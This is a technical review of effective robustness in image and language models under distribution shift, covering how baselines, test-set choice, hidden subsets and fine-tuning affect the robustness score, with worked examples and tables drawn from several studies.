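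The baseline models should also be trained on the same data, and the ID test set should come from the same source as that data. If this is impossible, the analyst can fit a separate line for each kind of training data or use several ID test sets. A single line fitted to models trained on different kinds of data, like the one with an R² of 0.216, mostly reflects how many models of each kind happened to be available.

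Finally, a study should report how ρ changes when it leaves out whole groups of baseline models. Bootstrapping keeps the mix of groups roughly constant, so it can't show how much ρ depends on that mix. Shi and colleagues did part of this by refitting their ImageNet and LAION baselines without the models trained on mixtures. Those models' average error rose only from 0.51 to 0.54 points on ImageNet-V2 but nearly doubled on ObjectNet, from 1.47 to 2.91. A ρ of two points on ObjectNet could therefore come from the choice of baseline models alone, while the same ρ on ImageNet-V2 would be much harder to explain that way.

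## How the score depends on the shifted test set

An effective robustness score describes a model's accuracy on one shifted test set, but the model's users will encounter other shifts. It therefore matters whether models that score high on one test set also score high on others.

Taori and colleagues compared ρ on ImageNet-V2 with robustness to two kinds of synthetic change. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, so corruption robustness explains about 6% of the variance in ρ and adversarial robustness explains almost none.

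Measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are, and ρ on ImageNet-V2 is a noisy score. If ρ has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across models and its sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, correcting for this error would raise the correlation from 0.24 to about 0.31, which is still too weak for corruptions to replace a natural test set.

Scores also differ between natural shifts. For example, with one ID test set, Shi and colleagues' LAION models had a much higher mean ρ on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet-V2.

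In *Models Out of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) looked for a measurable property of images and models that predicts where ρ will be high, focusing on spatial frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). They compared pruned networks, networks trained with augmentation, ensembles and zero-shot models on natural and synthetic shifts of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Frequencies gave some insight into why CLIP models are robust, but no known measure consistently explained robustness best, or even well, so for now the only way to learn a model's ρ on a new shift is to measure it.

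### One model, several test sets

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, studied the same question in language models, using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned seven open language models (four sizes of OPT and three of OLMo2) on 32, 64 or 128 sentence pairs from either the MNLI or SNLI dataset. They then tested each model on that dataset and seven others. They removed pairs labeled "neutral", leaving a yes-or-no choice for which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

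The table shows the accuracies of the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on 128 MNLI pairs, averaged over three runs. Each run is measured at the checkpoint with the best in-distribution accuracy.

| Test set | Content | OPT 30B (%) | OLMo2 32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (ID) | Ten genres of speech and writing | 89.0 | 87.4 |
| SNLI | Image captions | 86.8 | 81.8 |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 74.7 | 53.7 |
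| RTE | General | 71.2 | 69.2 |
| HANS | Pairs on which simple heuristics fail | 59.3 | 61.5 |
| ANLI | Pairs written to fool models | 53.0 | 68.3 |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 50.7 | 68.2 |
| PAWS | Sentences with scrambled words | 48.6 | 66.9 |

OLMo2 is slightly less accurate than OPT on MNLI, the ID test set, but 15 to 18 points more accurate on ANLI, WNLI and PAWS. It therefore has the higher ρ on those three for any baseline that rises with ID accuracy. On SciTail, OPT leads by 21 points, far more than its small ID advantage could explain. A developer who tested only on SciTail would therefore rank the two models' robustness in the opposite order from one who tested only on PAWS.

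Some of these differences are uncertain. OLMo2's ID accuracy varied by ±12 points between runs, but the gap between the models on PAWS is much larger than the variation there (±1.5 for OPT and ±2.6 for OLMo2). Boglioni and colleagues also could not determine whether either model had seen the test sets during pretraining. If OLMo2 had seen more of them than OPT, that could explain part of its lead.

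### Partial correlations during fine-tuning

To compare test sets within a single model, Boglioni and colleagues measured its accuracy repeatedly during fine-tuning. A model's accuracies on two OOD sets often rise together simply because the model is getting better at the task. They removed this effect by fitting a curve f for each OOD set d, which predicts OOD accuracy at checkpoint t from ID accuracy, and keeping the residual:

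e_d(t) = acc_d(t) − f_d(acc_id(t))

The partial correlation between two test sets is the ordinary correlation between their residuals. If f is a straight line, it follows directly from the three raw correlations:

r₁₂·ID = (r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations between ID accuracy and accuracy on each of the two OOD sets, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the two OOD accuracies. Suppose r₁ and r₂ are both 0.9. If r₁₂ is 0.90, the partial correlation is +0.47. If r₁₂ is 0.75, which still looks like strong agreement, the partial correlation is −0.32. In the second case, checkpoints that do better on one OOD set at a given ID accuracy tend to do worse on the other.

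The residual has the same form as effective robustness, but here the baseline is fitted to checkpoints of the same model, pooled over three runs, rather than to other models. The residuals therefore average about zero on every test set, however robust the model is. A partial correlation shows whether a model's residuals on two test sets rise and fall together, but not whether models with a high ρ on one set also have a high ρ on another.

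Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern. The same pair of test sets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations were no stronger in larger models, and they were similar overall whether models were trained on MNLI or SNLI. Using straight lines instead of flexible curves for f made little difference.

Part of this inconsistency may be noise. OPT 30B scores close to 50% on WNLI, PAWS and ANLI, so its residuals there can contain little information about skill. Changes in how often a model answers "yes" could also create positive or negative correlations, because answering "yes" more often raises accuracy on test sets with many "yes" answers and lowers it on those with few. Neighboring checkpoints are also nearly the same model, so a run provides fewer independent observations than it has checkpoints.

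The experiments also cover only one task and at most 128 training examples, so the results may not hold for models fine-tuned on a full dataset. The results are still a good reason to test a model on several shifted sets before calling it robust.

### Subsets on which better models do worse

Even a single test set can contain groups of images that the shift affects differently. Suppose a quarter of the photos from a new wildlife camera show animals at night. A weak model gets 60% of the daytime photos and 50% of the night photos right, and a stronger one gets 85% and 35%. Overall accuracy rises from 57.5% to 72.5%, although the stronger model is 15 points worse at night. If both models lie on the fitted line, each has a ρ of zero, so the score doesn't show the drop in night accuracy.

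Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such groups without knowing in advance what they have in common. It has four steps:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same ID data, and record which OOD examples each one gets right.
2. Choose a subset size S, and give every OOD example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1.
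3. Calculate each model's weighted accuracy on the OOD examples, and take the probit of this accuracy and of its ID accuracy.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation between the two as low as possible, with a penalty λ(S − Σs_j)² that keeps the total weight close to S.

The weights end up near 0 or 1, which defines the subset. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models to select examples, 20% to choose among the resulting selections and the remaining 20% to measure the correlation.

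They call a correlation below −0.3 a reversal. For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset they list as meeting this threshold. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less. The last column gives the correlation for the same number of examples, those that models most often got wrong.

| OOD data | Examples selected | r, all examples | r, selected | Rank correlation, selected | r, hardest examples |
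|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 | 0.54 |
| VLCS (photos from another collection) | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
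| Terra Incognita (a new wildlife camera) | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| PACS (sketches of objects) | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | +0.35 | 0.19 |

Random subsets of the same sizes had almost the same correlations as the full sets. Choosing the images least similar to the training data, measured by CLIP's features, often gave positive correlations too. In Terra Incognita, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the bobcats left out tended to be centered and in daylight.

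### Whether the search creates the reversal

A search through so many subsets could find a negative correlation by chance. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models for this task, so about 1,080 were available for selection. If those models' answers on the 71,433 X-rays were coin flips unrelated to their ID accuracy, each X-ray's correlation with ID accuracy would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.03. The 5,000 X-rays with the lowest correlations would then have an average correlation of about −0.058.

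That seems negligible, but averaging over K such examples cancels most of their other variation. If each has a correlation of −c with ID accuracy, accuracy on the whole subset has a correlation of about

−c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/K)

With c = 0.058 and K = 5,000, this is −0.97. The search could therefore find an almost perfect reversal in pure noise. But the coin flips would be different for new models, so their expected correlation would be zero. Salaudeen and colleagues measured −0.98 for a subset of this size on models not used in the selection, which is strong evidence that the reversal is more than chance differences between models.

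The held-out models still resembled those used for selection, because both groups contained variants of the same architectures. When Salaudeen and colleagues put different architecture families in the two groups, the correlations changed in strength, but the conclusions stayed the same. They illustrate this check with the X-ray task, which has the clearest reversals.

However, they did not hold out any examples, so the result shows that better models do worse on these particular X-rays, but not that the X-rays represent a kind of patient for whom the pattern would recur. A stronger test would be to use half of the patients to learn a rule for selecting examples, then apply that rule to the other half.

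Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than randomly chosen subsets would. But the searches used the same images, so the overlap mostly shows that the method is stable. Medical records provide some independent evidence. The label "Pleural Other", for conditions of the lining around the lungs, applied to 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of the full set. This difference is real but much too small to explain which X-rays the search chose. Using language models to describe the selected images gave inconsistent results.

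OODSelect has to reach the requested subset size, so it can fill a subset with examples on which all models agree. Suppose that accuracy on 1,000 examples falls steadily from 60% to 40% as ID accuracy rises. If we add 9,000 examples that every model gets right, accuracy on all 10,000 still falls steadily, from 96% to 94%. The correlation doesn't change on the raw scale and changes only slightly on the probit scale. The 77% for chest X-rays therefore doesn't mean that better models do worse on 77% of patients.

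The results for hospital 5 and PACS are weakened further because their rank correlations are positive while their ordinary correlations are negative. A few unusual models may explain these reversals, although Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers do not affect their findings. The X-ray and CivilComments results are much more secure because both measures agree.

### Difficult examples and wrong labels

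Salaudeen and colleagues argue that their subsets are not just difficult examples, because the examples that models misclassify most often usually have a correlation near zero. This check is weak for small subsets, where many of the correlations are exactly 0.00, probably because no model got any of the examples right and so accuracy did not vary. The equally large sets in the table are more informative. For X-rays and comments, the hardest examples have strongly positive correlations, so difficulty cannot explain the reversal. For VLCS and Terra Incognita, the hardest examples have correlations of −0.23 and −0.22, compared with −0.33 and −0.40 for the selected subsets. The standard errors are between 0.15 and 0.18, so difficulty could explain much of the effect in those two datasets.

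Wrong labels are another possible cause. In a two-class task, a model is marked correct on a mislabeled example only when it makes a mistake, so better models score lower on these examples. A moderate number of wrong labels, together with many examples on which all models agree, could produce a large subset with a negative correlation.

Results from zero-shot models, which match pictures with text, count against this explanation for the X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues found that zero-shot models with higher ID accuracy did better on the selected X-rays, with a correlation of 0.94. If the subset's trend came mainly from wrong labels, better zero-shot models should have done worse as well. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against concluding that these models are robust, because the ID and OOD images may both be unfamiliar to them or may both have been in their pretraining data.

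Even a real reversal can have more than one cause. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute it to spurious correlations, but Sanyal and colleagues showed that noisy training data and nuisance features can be enough to produce a downward trend. In the NeurIPS version of their abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that aggregation "can be" responsible for the usual upward trend. This more cautious wording fits the evidence better than their claim in the preprint that it often is.

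Salaudeen and colleagues recommend using the large subsets as separate test sets. This would reveal failures that the average hides, but it has the same drawback as ImageNet-A. The search selects examples against one population of models, so a model outside that population may look robust because it wasn't part of the search.

### Benchmarks that reward shortcuts

On many popular benchmarks, ordinary training reaches the highest OOD accuracy, even though it does nothing to discourage shortcuts. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues note in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) that benchmark results have cast doubt on the promise that causal modeling makes AI systems generalize better. In their ICLR 2026 paper on misspecified benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues reply that most of these benchmarks never test for shortcuts, because the shortcuts still work on the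 shifted data.

An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that a suitable test needs a shift that either reverses the non-causal correlations with the label or makes their signal sufficiently weak relative to the noise.

A small example shows what "sufficiently" means. Suppose the task is to tell cows from camels using two features, the animal's shape and the background. In the ID data, each feature has a mean of +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. One classifier uses only shape, and the other adds the two features. The shift multiplies the background's means by m, so the second classifier's accuracy becomes Φ((1 + m)/√2).

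| Background strength m | Shape only (%) | Shape and background (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ID data) | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| 0.5 | 84.1 | 85.6 |
| 0 | 84.1 | 76.0 |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.1 | 50.0 |

Using the background improves accuracy as long as the background keeps more than about 41% of its original strength. A test set with m = 0.5 contains a real change in the shortcut, but the classifier that relies on the shortcut is still more accurate than the one that ignores it. If researchers rank methods by OOD accuracy on this test set, they will reject the method that ignores the background.

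Effective robustness can still detect the difference, which is the best defense of ρ against the criticism. Suppose the ordinary models all use the two features equally but differ in how much weight they give to irrelevant noise. At m = 0.5 they lie exactly on a line with slope 0.75 through the origin of the probit plot. For a model with 84.1% ID accuracy, this line predicts 77.3% OOD accuracy. The shape-only classifier scores 84.1% both ID and OOD, so its ρ is +6.8 points. Its relative robustness τ, compared with the classifier that uses both features, is about −1.4 points.

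A tight line therefore doesn't make a test set useless for finding models that avoid shortcuts. But the criticism still holds in two cases. First, if the shift leaves the background unchanged, the line is the diagonal and the shape-only classifier has a ρ of zero. Second, if ordinary models rely on the background to different degrees, they no longer fall on one line, which makes any single ρ harder to interpret.

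Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a correlation can help on the shifted data as a whole and still be spurious, because it can harm particular groups. For example, an association between gender and occupation may hold in both training and test data and still bias a system's recommendations.

Stanford HAI reports that Salaudeen and colleagues advise preferring benchmarks without accuracy on the line and choosing models using tests that resemble the intended use. For new benchmarks, they suggest looking for events, such as a pandemic, that change the data in unplanned ways.

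The second part of that advice seems sounder than the first, because the better classifier depends on which cases matter. At m = 0.5, the classifier that uses the background is more accurate overall. But for a cow in front of a typical camel background (background value −1), it is right half the time, while the shape-only classifier is still right 84.1% of the time.

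## How pretrained models gain and lose effective robustness during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness, ρ, after every pass through the fine-tuning data, whereas most reported scores describe finished models. They found that pretrained image networks rise well above the fitted line partway through fine-tuning and often return to it by the end. They count as fine-tuning both training the whole network and training only a new last layer on frozen features, which other studies call a linear probe.

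The experiments used two groups of networks. The first was six common architectures, from AlexNet to Wide-ResNet-50-2, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The second was Big Transfer (BiT) networks, which are large ResNets, in three sizes. These were pretrained on ImageNet, on the full ImageNet collection, or on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. For comparison, networks with the same architectures were trained from random weights. The baselines were the lines for the replication studies, and a ρ counted as significant only if it lay outside the 95% confidence intervals of the baseline models.

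In all the pretrained networks, ρ started near zero, peaked in the middle of fine-tuning and then shrank, while accuracy on both test sets kept rising. Networks with random starting weights never had a significant ρ. The pattern was the same for different learning rates and for two loss functions.

The comparison with random weights is strict because the plots show whichever randomly initialized network reached the highest ρ. The peak heights are less representative, since Andreassen and colleagues first tried many more architectures and kept the six with the widest range of ρ.

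### Why ρ can fall while accuracy rises

ρ falls whenever OOD accuracy rises by less than the line predicts. On the CIFAR-10.1 line, an extra point of ID accuracy raises the prediction by about 1.5 points at 90% and 1.9 points at 95%. A network that gains one point on both test sets is therefore losing effective robustness. The table follows an invented fine-tuning run, using the constants of the real line:

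| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Predicted CIFAR-10.1 accuracy (%) | Actual CIFAR-10.1 accuracy (%) | ρ (points) | Share of expected drop avoided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 1.8 | 50 |
| 50 | 38.4 | 43.6 | 5.2 | 45 |
| 70 | 55.8 | 61.5 | 5.7 | 40 |
| 90 | 79.5 | 82.1 | 2.6 | 25 |
| 95 | 87.8 | 88.9 | 1.1 | 15 |
| 98 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 0.2 | 5 |

Actual accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 rises at every step, but ρ peaks at 70% ID accuracy and then almost disappears.

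The last column falls from the start, so the peak in ρ is partly a product of how ρ is defined. A new last layer with random weights begins at chance, about 10% on CIFAR-10. At that accuracy the fitted line predicts a drop of only 0.9 points, so a model that lost no accuracy under the shift would have a ρ of just 0.9, however much the network learned in pretraining. Such a model would have a ρ of 14.2 at 70% ID accuracy and 3.9 at 98%.

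Andreassen and colleagues point this out in an appendix. When they divided ρ by the expected drop, the curves for the BiT networks had no such peak and mostly declined throughout fine-tuning. So it is more accurate to say that pretrained networks start with an advantage and gradually lose it than that they become robust and then stop being so.

The disappearance of ρ at the end of fine-tuning is real, at least on ImageNet-V2. The largest BiT network finished with an ImageNet accuracy just below PNASNet-large's 82.9%. At that accuracy, the fitted line still predicts a drop of more than ten points, which leaves plenty of room for a positive ρ. But the network's ρ was only about one point, roughly the size of the sampling error.

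Stopping fine-tuning when ρ peaks would give up too much accuracy. At that point, the same network was less accurate on ImageNet than AlexNet, which scores 56.5%. Even if its accuracy had not dropped under the shift, it would have scored below 57% on ImageNet-V2, while the fully fine-tuned network scored above 70%.

### What raises the peak

Peak effective robustness during fine-tuning depended on the pretraining data. Andreassen and colleagues compared BiT networks pretrained on random subsets of JFT, from 1.28 million to 128 million images, and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The peak rose with the amount of data up to 32 million images and then leveled off, perhaps because every network had the same number of pretraining steps. More diverse data also seemed to help. For the two larger network sizes, pretraining on JFT gave the highest peak and ordinary ImageNet the lowest.

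This fits the earlier finding that more data from the ID distribution only moves models along the line. Extra data raises ρ when it comes from a different distribution, as the Gaussian theory would suggest.

Larger networks usually had higher peaks as well, but the smallest BiT network pretrained only on ImageNet had a higher peak than the two larger networks with the same pretraining. Its peak was also higher than those of networks of the same size pretrained on more data. Andreassen and colleagues can't tell whether this is a real effect or a quirk of how that network was pretrained.

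Two sets of BiT networks were pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, and one set was then also trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet. When both were fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the set with the extra stage had a peak effective robustness about one point lower. That stage used a smaller and less varied dataset, and the networks lost some of the benefit of the larger one.

Effective robustness (ρ) also depends on which examples are used for fine-tuning. A ResNet-18 trained on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images reached a higher ρ than one trained on 5,000 random images, and one trained on the 5,000 easiest reached a lower ρ. This was true with and without pretraining, although each result comes from a single run. In their 2021 preprint, Andreassen and colleagues suggest that hard CIFAR-10 images may be more like those in CIFAR-10.1, which seems to contain more difficult pictures. If so, choosing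 hard examples partly means training on data closer to the shifted test set. The network trained on hard images also had lower ID accuracy.

### Where some robustness remains

How much effective robustness a model keeps after fine-tuning depends on the shift. Andreassen and colleagues tested one BiT network, pretrained on JFT and fine-tuned on ImageNet, on three shifted sets. By the end of fine-tuning, its ρ had fallen to zero on ImageNet-V2 but was still above zero on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, where its accuracy leveled off at around 60%. They don't know why. The 2022 journal version has the same main numbers as the preprint but adds this dependence to its list of main findings.

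Miller and colleagues also found mixed results. Fine-tuned ImageNet networks deviated from the ordinary line on iWildCam, but not on CIFAR-10.2 or satellite images. Crabbé and colleagues found that the ResNet-50 version of CLIP still had an effective robustness (ρ) of about 8 points after fine-tuning, averaged over five shifts. The claim that fine-tuning removes effective robustness is therefore well supported for close replications of the original test set, but too strong for sketches, unusual viewpoints or new cameras.

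### Models used without fine-tuning

Miller and colleagues use zero-shot models, which are pretrained networks that have not been trained on the task's own data, to separate two possible causes of the accuracy drop between CIFAR-10 and its replication. Training on CIFAR-10 may bias a model toward patterns that work better on CIFAR-10 than on the replication, or the replication may be harder. An ImageNet network that has never trained on CIFAR-10 should not have this bias, so if bias were the only cause, it should do equally well on both test sets. Such networks lose less accuracy than networks trained on CIFAR-10, but they still lose some, so both causes seem to contribute.

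Training a classifier on CLIP's features removes most of its effective robustness. On ImageNet-V2, the best zero-shot CLIP model had a high ρ, while the best CLIP linear probe had a ρ of about zero. Miller and colleagues likewise found that linear probes were generally closer to the fitted line than zero-shot models.

CLIP differs from ordinary image networks in several ways, including its captions, its training method and its very large dataset. To narrow down which differences matter, Andreassen and colleagues took a BiT network trained on JFT, which has category labels instead of captions. They used an existing class map to match JFT categories to ImageNet classes, so the network could classify ImageNet pictures without training on them. It was about five points less accurate than CLIP on ImageNet but had about the same ρ on ImageNet-V2.

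So a high ρ doesn't require captions. Andreassen and colleagues conclude that zero-shot use itself explains much of CLIP's score, but their CIFAR-10 results suggest that it isn't special. Most BiT networks used zero-shot on CIFAR-10 had some effective robustness, but no more than pretrained networks had in the middle of fine-tuning. What the two groups have in common is broad pretraining and little adaptation to the ID data. (The objection of Shi and colleagues applies here too, since for a zero-shot model the "ID" pictures are also from an unfamiliar source.)

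### Mistakes that other models don't make

According to Mania and Sra's argument, a model can be far from the line only if it has high dominance probabilities or if the shift greatly changes how often some patterns of answers occur. Andreassen and colleagues checked both possibilities using the ImageNet testbed, a BiT network at its peak and at the end of fine-tuning, and CLIP with and without a trained last layer.

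The BiT network at its peak and zero-shot CLIP had higher dominance probabilities than any of the ordinary models, so Mania and Sra's guess about CLIP was right. The frequencies of the answer patterns changed little, and 99.8% of them stayed within the limits Mania and Sra had proposed. The changes may have been small because the makers of ImageNet-V2 tried to match ImageNet, and the frequencies could change more under a larger shift.

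After fine-tuning, the BiT network's dominance probabilities looked like those of ordinary models. CLIP's also fell when it got a trained last layer, but they stayed unusually high. On average they were slightly above the fine-tuned BiT network's, even though CLIP's ρ was about zero and BiT's was about one point. So making different mistakes from other models is not enough to make a model robust, because its mistakes also have to become relatively less common under the shift.

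Some of the difference shows up on the hardest images. Every testbed model misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images, about 2,400 pictures. The best BiT network got 10% of these right and zero-shot CLIP about 8%, whereas random guessing would get two or three pictures right. BiT's 237 correct answers were spread over 198 classes, and Andreassen and colleagues looked through all of them and found no pattern.

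They interpret this as a different scale of difficulty, on which some pictures that are hard for ordinary models are easier. The two scales must still overlap a lot, because 10% is far below the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures. Some of the 237 "correct" answers may also match wrong labels, since Guo found that two thirds of the ImageNet-V2 images missed by an entire group of classifiers were mislabeled.

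### Remedies that didn't work

Preventing forgetting during fine-tuning did not preserve effective robustness, at least on CIFAR-10.1. Andreassen and colleagues tested whether forgetting explained the loss of robustness, since a network often gets worse at its first task as it learns a second. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet dropped from 69% to 39% accuracy on that dataset by the time it reached 92% on CIFAR-10. When they mixed ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data, the model still had 63% accuracy on ImageNet at the end. But its ρ on CIFAR-10.1 fell just as it had without them, even with 100 batches of ImageNet images for every batch from CIFAR-10.

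The new last layer could also have caused the loss of robustness, since it starts from random weights. To test this, they kept the original layer with its 1,000 ImageNet classes and trained it to predict the ImageNet classes that correspond to each CIFAR-10 class. This made no significant difference to the final ρ, whether or not the training data included ImageNet pictures. They also tried a penalty that keeps the layer's weights close to their pretrained values. A weak penalty didn't help, and a strong one kept the network from reaching high ID accuracy.

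The third idea was to use hard examples, which had raised the peak. One schedule started with all of CIFAR-10 and gradually removed the easiest images until only 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 remained. This had no visible effect on ρ. Switching an accurate network to hard images late in training raised ρ but lowered ID accuracy.

### Feature distortion

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) give a more detailed explanation in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They argue that fine-tuning changes a network's features for images like the fine-tuning data but leaves its features for other images mostly unchanged. The last layer adapts to the changed features and no longer suits the unchanged ones.

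They prove this for a simple network that predicts a number from an input x:

f(x) = vᵀBx

The matrix B turns the input into features, and the vector v is the last layer, which combines the features into a prediction. If the rows of X are the training inputs and Y holds the correct outputs, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

If a direction u is orthogonal to every training input, then Xu = 0, so gradient updates never change Bu, the features in that direction.

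A small example shows why this causes errors. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has produced the single feature x₁ + x₂, which only needs doubling. In all the fine-tuning data, x₂ is zero. The model computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), with b₁ and b₂ starting at 1 and v at 0.

- Linear probing keeps b₁ and b₂ fixed and learns v = 2. The model is then correct for every input.
- Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2. With very small steps it stops at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60, while b₂ stays at 1.

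The fine-tuned model therefore computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. It fits the fine-tuning data perfectly, but for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it gives 1.25 instead of 2. Stopping early wouldn't help, because v rises steadily from 0 to 1.25 and the error on x₂ is even larger along the way. The error comes from the poor starting value of v. If v had started at 2, fine-tuning would have changed nothing, which is the idea behind training the last layer first and then the whole network.

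On ten real distribution shifts, fine-tuning the whole network averaged 85% ID accuracy and 59% OOD accuracy, while linear probing averaged 83% and 66%. Fine-tuning's disadvantage in ρ is larger than the seven-point gap in OOD accuracy, because its higher ID accuracy also raises its expected OOD accuracy. Kumar and colleagues also checked the mechanism and found that fine-tuning did change features more for ID images than for OOD images.

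The theory of Kumar and colleagues requires good pretrained features and a shift large enough to involve directions missing from the training data. Fine-tuning could beat linear probing under the shift when they used an older pretraining method with worse features, or when they tested on a close replication such as CIFAR-10.1.

However, feature distortion can't explain all of the lost robustness. In most of Andreassen and colleagues' BiT experiments, only the last layer was trainable, so the features could not change, yet ρ still rose and fell. For the six smaller architectures, training the whole network and training only the last layer gave about the same ρ on CIFAR-10.1. CIFAR-10.1 is a close shift, and Kumar and colleagues expect distortion to do little harm on such shifts.

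The loss of effective robustness seems to have two causes. A last layer trained on ID data learns to rely on whichever features work best there, even if the features are frozen. On larger shifts, changing the features does further damage. The first cause would also explain why replaying the pretraining images didn't help, since replay doesn't stop the last layer from specializing in CIFAR-10.

### Training on a few examples

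Adapting a model with very little training data can be worse than leaving it unchanged. *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* compared zero-shot CLIP with CLIP models that had a new last layer trained on small samples, which for ImageNet contained 1, 5 or about 13 images per class. The accuracies in the table are averaged over three sample sizes for each dataset, and the OOD accuracy for ImageNet is also averaged over five shifted sets.

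| Dataset | Zero-shot, ID (%) | Zero-shot, OOD (%) | New last layer, ID (%) | New last layer, OOD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.9 | 57.4 | 50.8 | 27.5 |
| iWildCam (animal species) | 9.7 | 16.8 | 23.8 | 19.1 |
| Camelyon17 (tumor tissue) | 50.5 | 51.6 | 84.9 | 77.3 |

On ImageNet, the new last layer lowered ID accuracy by 17 points and OOD accuracy by 30 points. The features were frozen, so distortion did not cause these drops. CLIP's text descriptions of the classes made a better classifier than a handful of images could. On the other two datasets, zero-shot CLIP was nearly useless, and even a small amount of training data helped.

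The study also reports ρ and τ for models trained on all of the data, with τ measured against a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels. For ImageNet, zero-shot CLIP had a ρ of 30.3 and a τ of 10.8. A CLIP model fine-tuned in two stages, starting with the last layer, had a ρ of 19.6 and a τ of 13.8. Fine-tuning therefore lowered effective robustness by almost 11 points but raised accuracy on the shifted pictures by 3 points.

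The two measures disagreed more on iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP had a ρ of +8.5 and a τ of −23.2. It looks robust by ρ only because its ID accuracy is so low that the baseline predicts almost no accuracy under shift. On Camelyon17 its ρ was −14.6, but the baseline had an R² of only 0.50, so the study sensibly gives more weight to τ.

Narrower pretraining sometimes gave better results. DINO, which was pretrained without labels on ImageNet alone, did better than CLIP on both iWildCam and Camelyon17 when each model got a new last layer. On Camelyon17, the gap under distribution shift was 7 points. CLIP's web images probably include few tissue slides, so their variety may not help much on that dataset.

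### Large pretraining sets and small fine-tuning sets

The most dramatic losses come from Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*. They fine-tuned networks on one ImageNet variant, such as ImageNet-Sketch, tested them on seven others, and repeated this for each of eight variants. Their score is the average change in accuracy on the other sets, so it measures relative robustness τ, not ρ. All of the networks in the main experiment had already trained on ImageNet after their original pretraining. The table shows results for one architecture, a medium-sized vision transformer:

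| Original pretraining data | Average accuracy before (%) | Change after fine-tuning the whole network (points) | Change after linear probing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with strong augmentation | 41.8 | +1.3 | +0.7 |
| Full ImageNet collection | 48.9 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Full ImageNet collection, with strong augmentation | 56.6 | −5.5 | −0.3 |
| OpenAI's 400 million captioned pictures | 60.6 | −38.0 | −2.0 |
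| LAION-2B (2 billion captioned pictures) | 60.4 | −38.1 | −2.0 |

The networks pretrained on the most data started out the most accurate on the shifted sets but ended up the least accurate, at about 22%.

The small gain in the first row may not be real. The network's ObjectNet accuracy is 25.7% before fine-tuning and about 33% after almost any kind of fine-tuning, including a method that changed its accuracy on the other sets by no more than 0.3 points, so the starting accuracy was probably measured differently. Correcting for this would remove most of the 1.3-point gain, but the correction would be small compared with a loss of 38 points.

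Hwang and colleagues looked for the cause of the collapse. Unfamiliar drawing styles can't fully explain it, because fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet validation pictures caused a similar loss. Overfitting also seems an unlikely cause, since the OpenAI network learned its new data the most slowly and still lost accuracy on the other sets early on. The size of the fine-tuning set had a large effect. When they fine-tuned a LAION-2B model on small subsets of the ImageNet training data, its accuracy fell sharply on both ImageNet and the shifted sets, and changing the learning rate or training time did not prevent this.

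When accuracy falls on ImageNet itself, the network has become worse in general, and ρ could even rise. This differs from losing effective robustness while ID accuracy improves. These networks lost only two points under linear probing, so the damage evidently comes from changing their features, as Kumar and colleagues would predict. But ordinary feature distortion doesn't explain why the damage is so much worse after pretraining on captioned web pictures, and Hwang and colleagues leave the cause open.

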